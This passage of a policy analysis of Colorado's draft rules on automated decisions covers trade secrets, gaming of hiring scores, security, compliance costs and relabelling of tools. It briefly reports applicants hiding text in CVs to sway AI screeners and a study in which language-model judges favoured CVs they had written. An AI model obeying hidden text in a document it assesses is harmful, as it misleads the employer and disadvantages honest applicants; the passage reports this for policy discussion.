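Colorado law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret and valuable and its owner has taken steps to keep it from others. A vendor's name rarely qualifies, since applicants often create an account on the vendor's own website. AFSA points out that many vendor contracts contain confidentiality clauses. But under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer could withhold only trade secrets and information that state or federal law protects. It isn't clear that a contractual promise not to name a vendor puts the name in either category.

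An employer reveals little of value to competitors by describing the order of steps in general terms, because most screening products extract data, score it and show a recruiter the highest scores. The prompts and the rules for choosing between models are more sensitive, since a vendor may have spent months refining them, but an applicant has little use for those details.

The cut-off of 70 is the employer's own policy and would be useless to a rival with a different scoring model. The scoring model's weights, the values it learned in training, are the strongest candidate for secrecy. Anyone who copied them would have much of the product, but a rejected applicant could learn almost nothing from them. A disclosure rule can therefore protect the most valuable secrets while withholding little that she would want.

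Colorado's drafts would not require companies to disclose weights or prompts, so the business groups concentrate on scores and data sources. Crenshaw argues that a score often reflects a proprietary model and that disclosing the score could help someone reverse-engineer the model's logic. He would have companies disclose the categories of data behind a score instead, so a rejected applicant might see "employment history" rather than a score of 61.

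One score reveals very little about the model that produced it. If a model added up 20 weighted factors, an applicant who knew her own data and score would have one equation with 20 unknown weights. A competitor would need at least 20 people's records to work out the weights, and real models are usually more complicated. AFSA itself says that a consumer acting alone is unlikely to be able to reverse-engineer a creditor's model. It worries about bad actors, who could collect many people's records.

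Credit scores suggest that a model can remain useful after a fair amount of disclosure. American lenders have to give people the credit score that contributed to a refusal. FICO, whose scores most large lenders use, keeps its detailed formula secret but publishes the approximate importance of each group of factors, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed.

Disclosing data sources may expose trade secrets in some cases but not others. A landlord's use of court records is no secret, but a list of every data broker a lender buys from might reveal which unusual data it has found useful, information its competitors would want.

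AFSA also complains that developers have a defined way to withhold trade secrets while deployers have no comparable protection when someone requests their own data. This is only partly right, because under the August draft, the rule on adverse outcome disclosures does not require a deployer to reveal a trade secret, although the deployer must tell the person that it has withheld something. AFSA has a better case for asking the state to clarify the rule on requests for personal data.

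Consumer groups worry about the opposite problem. In July, before Colorado drafted its rules, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (2026) sent the state requests that, according to EPIC, included specific guidance on disclosing data, clearer rules for giving notice, and risk assessments before deployment. In October EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm, though EPIC called the rules a positive step overall.

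Under the trade-secret exception, the deployer decides what is secret, and an applicant who disagrees can't sue under the act. In the EU, a company that claims secrecy must instead show the material to an authority or a court. This outside scrutiny is worth having, since Idaho called its faulty budget formula a trade secret.

### Gaming

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, gives the standard account of gaming. It describes a two-move game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether changing her data is worth it to get a better result. A sensible decision-maker expects this and chooses a rule that will still work after people react.

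In the hiring example, suppose that reaching the recruiter is worth £100 to every applicant. Each extra point of score costs £10 in time and effort to obtain by tricks that make nobody better at the job. An applicant will use the tricks if

£10 × (cut-off − honest score) ≤ £100

which means that she is at most 10 points short. Ignore the parser's errors for the moment, and say that 150 people honestly score 70 or more. Of these, 110 score between 70 and 79. Another 100 people score between 60 and 69.

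| Rule | Who uses tricks | Who reaches the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 70, kept secret | Nobody | The 150 best |
| Cut-off of 70, published | The 100 who score 60 to 69 | The 150 best and those 100 |
| Cut-off of 80, published | The 110 who score 70 to 79 | The 150 best |

By publishing a higher cut-off, the employer gets back the 150 people it wanted, but 110 of them have had to inflate their scores to keep their places. If their honest scores are evenly spread, they spend an average of £55 each, or about £6,000 altogether. An applicant whose honest score is 74 and who refuses to inflate it loses her interview. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

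The example makes publication look worse than it usually would, because it assumes that applicants know exactly how the employer turns a CV into a score. They can't work that out from the number 70. Universities publish the pass marks for their exams without much worry, since a student who knows the mark still has to answer the questions.

AFSA argues that disclosing exact score cut-offs invites gaming, and reads Colorado's August draft as requiring lenders to do so. Even if the draft doesn't require it, rejected applicants who know their scores can compare them. If 30 of them post their scores online and the highest is 69, anyone can guess that the cut-off is about 70. An employer that reveals scores should assume its cut-off will become public too.

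Gaming depends much more on which features raise a score, and on whether people can fake them:

| What the applicant changes | Can she fake it? | Likely effect of revealing that it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases copied from the job description | Easily | Most people copy them and they stop being informative |
| Years of experience | On paper, until someone calls a former employer | Some people lie, so the employer has to check |
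| A professional licence | Not if the employer checks the register | More people earn one |
| A one-column layout | There is nothing to fake | The parser reads more CVs correctly |

The employer should welcome the change in the last row because it makes the employer's data more accurate, even though it looks like gaming for applicants to change their CVs to suit the software. Warning people about two-column CVs would probably have saved the woman with the missing years.

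An employer can also choose features that reward real improvement. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) worked out when a scoring rule can lead people to put in the right kind of effort instead of gaming the rule. They proved that if any reasonable rule can do this, a simple weighted sum can. That weakens the case for a complicated secret formula chosen mainly because people can't work it out.

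Secrecy doesn't stop applicants from adapting. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion because they assumed that AI favours analytical traits, whether or not the system assessing them did. Telling people only that AI is used could therefore change how they present themselves without informing them of the criteria.

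Some applicants go further and hide text in their CVs. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for jobs, valued carefully tailored applications before language models could write them, but not afterward. They estimated that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often as a result. Applicants don't need a published scoring rule to hide text in a CV or to tailor an application with a language model.

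The name of a language model may be the one architectural fact that clearly helps people game a system. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. In their simulations of 24 occupations, applicants whose CVs came from the model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. An employer could reasonably withhold the model's name until after the decision, although applicants have a good chance of guessing it because there are so few popular models. Testing for the bias and removing it is a better remedy.

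Hiding the rule can even make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who have to infer a secret rule from other people's results. These people adapt to what they guess the rule is, and the decision-maker can no longer predict how they will adapt. The paper gives conditions under which a published rule makes fewer errors than a secret one. An employer therefore can't assume that secrecy improves accuracy, though the paper doesn't settle whether it would in any particular employer's case.

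### Security

Naming a system's components can help an attacker choose a target, because an attacker who knows of a weakness in a product can look for organisations that use it. AFSA raises this concern about naming data suppliers, which could help a fraudster map a lender's connections. An exact version number is more sensitive than a name because it may show whether the organisation has installed the latest fix.

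Much of this information is already public. Vendors name their customers in advertising, and employers ask for experience with particular products in job advertisements. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index ran on one of three families of models. The US standards agency NIST has long advised, in its *Guide to General Server Security* (2008), that a system's security should not depend on keeping its components secret. If a bank or an employer would be at risk because people knew the name of its parser, it has a weakness that secrecy won't protect for long.

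As a compromise on version numbers, the employer could print a code in each rejection letter that changes whenever a component does. Two applicants could then tell whether the same version had assessed them, and a regulator could ask the employer what the code stood for. But a researcher who found a fault in version 4 would need the employer's help to warn the people it affected.

Deployers have more reason to keep the details of fraud detection systems secret than those of systems that rank job applicants. A bank that told people exactly which signals made it doubt their identity would teach impostors what to avoid. AFSA wants Colorado to state more clearly that deployers need not disclose anything that would compromise such checks. That seems right for the signals, but it doesn't justify hiding that an automated check stopped an application, or how honest customers can prove their identity.

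Personal data creates a bigger security problem than architecture does. AFSA warns that a channel that verifies people and then sends them the data behind a decision is an attractive target. *GDPArrrrr* (2019) provides good evidence for this. Pavur and Knerr sent GDPR requests in the name of Pavur's fiancée, with her consent. About a quarter of the 83 organisations that said they held data on her handed it over without checking who was asking.

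An employer that sends out extracted work histories therefore has to check identities, which takes time and money. A description of the system needs no such check because it is the same for everyone. AFSA objected that the August draft's deadlines left no time for verification. But the draft would have required immediate access only to facts such as the system's name, version and data sources, most of which a company could put on a web page. According to Staney, the adopted text allows 15 days to answer a request for more information.

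### Keeping a notice up to date

A notice that was accurate when the employer wrote it can be wrong by the time an applicant reads it. Suppose a component changes every two months and the employer revises its notice every three. The notice is wrong from the change in month 2 until the revision in month 3, and again from the change in month 4 until the revision in month 6. The pattern then repeats, so the notice is out of date half the time.

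Only the names and versions of components go out of date this quickly. The order of steps changes when someone redesigns the system, and the recruiter's role changes when the employer reorganises the work. An employer could replace its language model five times in a year, and "nobody reads applications below 70" would still be true. The facts that are easiest to keep up to date are also the most useful for correcting an applicant's picture of what happened.

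For the rest, keeping a dated record of each application works better than constantly revising a public notice. The record would state when the system processed the application, which version of each component it used, what the cut-off was, and whether anyone opened the file. At 500 bytes each, the records for 1,000 applicants would take up half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. The rejection letter could then describe the system as it was when it assessed the applicant. If an update halfway through the hiring round made scores jump, the employer could also see which applicants the system had scored before and after it.

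A version number can show that a system has changed but not how, and some changes don't alter the number. The employer could lower its cut-off from 70 to 65, or the vendor could rewrite its prompt, while the product was still called version 4. A supplier might also change its model without announcing it. The record should therefore include settings as well as versions. Running the same test CVs through the system repeatedly would catch some of the changes the record missed.

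Data sources are harder to track than software. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, warns that companies may need information their vendors don't now supply about individual decisions and the origins of data. A vendor's standard assurance that it collected data lawfully doesn't reveal where the data came from. AFSA says that often no single business in the chain can trace every item to its source.

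Crenshaw would prefer that companies disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records", or, failing that, name only the sources that supplied data to them directly. The second suggestion is more reasonable, because a category wouldn't tell people whom to contact about a mistake. A tenant whose record contains someone else's eviction could go to the broker that the landlord named, and the broker could send her to the court or to another broker. But if three companies each took 45 days to answer, she would need four and a half months to find the mistake, and by then someone else would have rented the flat.

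### What compliance costs

AFSA provides the most specific figure for Colorado. One of its members estimated that complying for adverse employment decisions alone, at 10 to 15 a year, would take four to six months of work and cost more than $200,000. At $200,000, that is about $13,000 to $20,000 per decision in the first year. Most of this is presumably set-up cost, so spreading it over five years would reduce it to roughly $2,700 to $4,000 per decision, before running costs.

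The figure is one company's internal estimate, which AFSA chose for a letter asking for lighter rules. It also covers everything the rules require, including human review and data requests, so it is weak evidence of what it costs to describe a system. An employer that rejects 850 people for a single job would spend much less per decision. A company that makes only 15 such decisions a year might find it cheaper to let a person make them.

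Colorado has not published its own estimate of what businesses will have to spend. Crenshaw fairly complains that without a quantitative analysis, it is hard to judge whether the timetable is realistic. According to the Colorado Attorney General's website, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication, but that gave businesses little time to read the rules and decide whether to ask for one.

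CalMatters, a news organisation, reported in May 2025 that staff at California's privacy agency estimated that narrowing its rules on automated decision-making technology would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses covered by the earlier version. Total costs would fall by 83%, slightly less than the number of businesses covered, so the saving would come from covering fewer businesses rather than from making compliance cheaper for the rest.

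Deployers can cut some costs without giving anyone less information. AFSA says many of its members already send an email first and post a letter only to people who don't receive or open it, whereas the August draft would have required both for nearly everyone. If 90% of the 850 rejected applicants received and opened the email, the deployer would post 85 letters instead of 850.

AFSA's preferred text for the disclosure itself would remove more information and save lenders less. It would tell a borrower that an automated system had generated "electronic scoring metrics" and evaluated her application, which is little more than a notice that AI was used. She would have to request anything further.

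### Whether deployers drop their tools or relabel them

AFSA warns that heavy duties could make lenders abandon automation that helps people, such as automatic increases in credit limits and models that use bank account data to lend to people with little credit history. It adds that lenders typically use models to send fewer debts to collectors, and might send more if each referral required a disclosure. The state doesn't seem to have accepted this argument, since PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection.

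The warning is plausible for tools that a company barely needs, but AFSA gives no example of a lender withdrawing one. Whether a withdrawal would hurt anyone also depends on what replaces the tool. A person with little credit history might lose a loan if the bank went back to a cruder rule, while a job applicant would probably gain if an employer dropped a parser that it could not explain and had never tested.

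New York's experience suggests that relabelling is the more likely response. Most of the employers that answered the survey there said that the law didn't apply to them, and employers could say the same under the definitions in the newer laws. An employer could escape California's rules by overstating its recruiter's role in a decision. This would help less in Colorado because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, the definition there also includes tools that only guide or assist a decision.

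Colorado's rules also exclude functions such as routing, summarisation and search, according to Seyfarth. A vendor could rename its ranking product "candidate search" and have the recruiter type in the job requirements before the same list appeared. The new name shouldn't exempt the product if its ranking still determines whose CV the recruiter opens, but someone would have to check what the product does.

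Business groups have asked for broader exclusions. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the August draft could cover a broad range of ordinary business activity. Crenshaw later asked the state to confirm that fixed rules such as "if-then" cut-offs are not covered ADMT, because they exercise no discretion. This exclusion is sensible for a rule that rejects applicants without a required licence. But if it also applied to the rule that rejects everyone who scores below 70, the employer could attribute 850 rejections to a simple threshold without disclosing the models that produced the scores.

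SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for a similar exception for automated sorting that prepares cases for human review. The merits of this exception depend on whether a person still reads the cases that the software sorts out. If a person reads every case, the software affects only the order in which they are read. In the hiring example, it determines whose applications a person reads.

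A regulator could make relabelling riskier by requiring each company to write down, before it uses a tool, why it believes the tool is exempt. The employer would have to state who reads which applications, and whoever signed the statement would have to explain it if an applicant complained. This would take an honest company perhaps an hour per tool, and it would give the authorities a statement to check when an employer has published no notice.
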